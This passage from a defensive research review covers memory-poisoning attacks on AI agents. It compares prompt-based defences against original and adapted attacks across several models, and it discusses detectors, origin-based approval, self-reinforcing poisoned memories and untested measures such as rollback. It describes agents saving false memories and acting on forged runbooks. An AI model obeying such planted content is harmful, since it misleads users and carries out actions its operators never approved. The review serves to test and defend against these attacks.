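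These results are the best of any defence tested, but they depend on the system labelling each channel correctly, and the promotional links would probably defeat that labelling. The rule also covers only actions such as payments and changed settings. It wouldn't protect an engineer who follows a forged runbook, and Louck reports that false memories still biased the agents' answers.

### Attackers who adapt

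In most of these tests, the attackers didn't know the defence. Pulipaka and colleagues gave their attack generator access to the defended prompt and let it try again. Of the four prompt-based defences they tested on all six models, two let through the fewest false memories on average. One was an optimised set of instructions that told the assistant not to save memories from outside content. The other combined simpler instructions with markers around untrusted text, which NIST's taxonomy also recommends. The table shows the share of false behaviour memories that the models saved.

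| Model | No defence | Optimised instructions: original attack | Optimised instructions: adapted attack | Instructions and markers: original attack | Instructions and markers: adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
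| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

The optimised instructions appeared very effective against the original attack, but on Kimi the adapted attack succeeded ten times as often. Markers worked better on Kimi but failed on DeepSeek. A team can't assume that a defence tested on one model will protect another, so it should repeat the test whenever it changes models. Some adapted attacks did worse than the originals, which suggests that the attack generator was not very strong and that a determined attacker could do better.

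Pulipaka and colleagues also trained simple detectors on the internal activity of models while the models read documents. The detectors separated poisoned from harmless documents well, but they require access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted assistant normally lack.

Louck's tests included attackers who knew the origin-based design and forged official-sounding confirmations in their text. None succeeded, because the design ignores claims in a text about itself. Karunanidhi planned to test the Aegis filter against adaptive attackers but did not finish in time.

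### Agreement between memories and human approval

OWASP's threat guide calls for validation by several agents, and a system could also compare a new memory with older ones. However, attackers can easily fake agreement. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* cites forged reasoning records that defeated consensus-based defences because the agent's own memories came to support each other.

Yang and colleagues measured how such support can build up without further effort from the attacker. When an agent acts on a poisoned memory, it may save a record of what it did, and that new entry is poisoned too. With the optimised attacks, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one entry created this way.

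Such copies don't add support for an action in Louck's design, because it counts independent trusted sources instead of entries. Requiring more sources makes the rule stricter but also sends more legitimate actions to a person. With a threshold of three, the system never automatically approved an action that only two sources supported.

There is little evidence on whether human approval works. Louck simulated the user's confirmation and didn't test whether real people would notice a bad request. The Gemini demonstration gives a reason for doubt, because the user replied before the save, but to a different question. An approval step would have to show the exact text to be stored and where it came from, and accept only an answer to that request. Embrace The Red recommends explicit confirmation before an assistant saves any memory, but if an agent saves hundreds of notes a day, people may start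 approving them without reading.

### Recommendations that these studies leave untested

Several measures that OWASP, MITRE or NIST recommend have no measured result in these studies, though tests may exist elsewhere:

- **Expiry.** Nobody compared a 30-day limit with a 90-day one. In MemoryDojo, four of the five systems acted on the poison less often as sessions passed, but Letta kept doing so at about the same rate, so the right period probably depends on the memory system.
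- **Rollback.** Karunanidhi restored the poisoned memory to its clean state between experiments, using a list of every planted entry. A defender wouldn't have that list.
- **Separation.** MINJA's designers recommend isolating memories, but the attack studies don't measure how much isolation helps or what users lose by it.
- **Monitoring for unusual writes.** *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* cites a detector that was accurate in offline tests but raised a false alarm on almost all harmless use that followed the same pattern.
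- **Approval of runbook changes.** PoisonedRAG starts with the malicious texts already in the store, so it can't show how many a reviewer would have stopped.

The missing test of runbook approval matters most to the security team, because approval is the control that best fits its wiki. The team could run a small test itself by asking a colleague to submit twenty edited runbooks to a test copy of the wiki, five of them with a harmful change, and counting how many of the five the reviewers catch.
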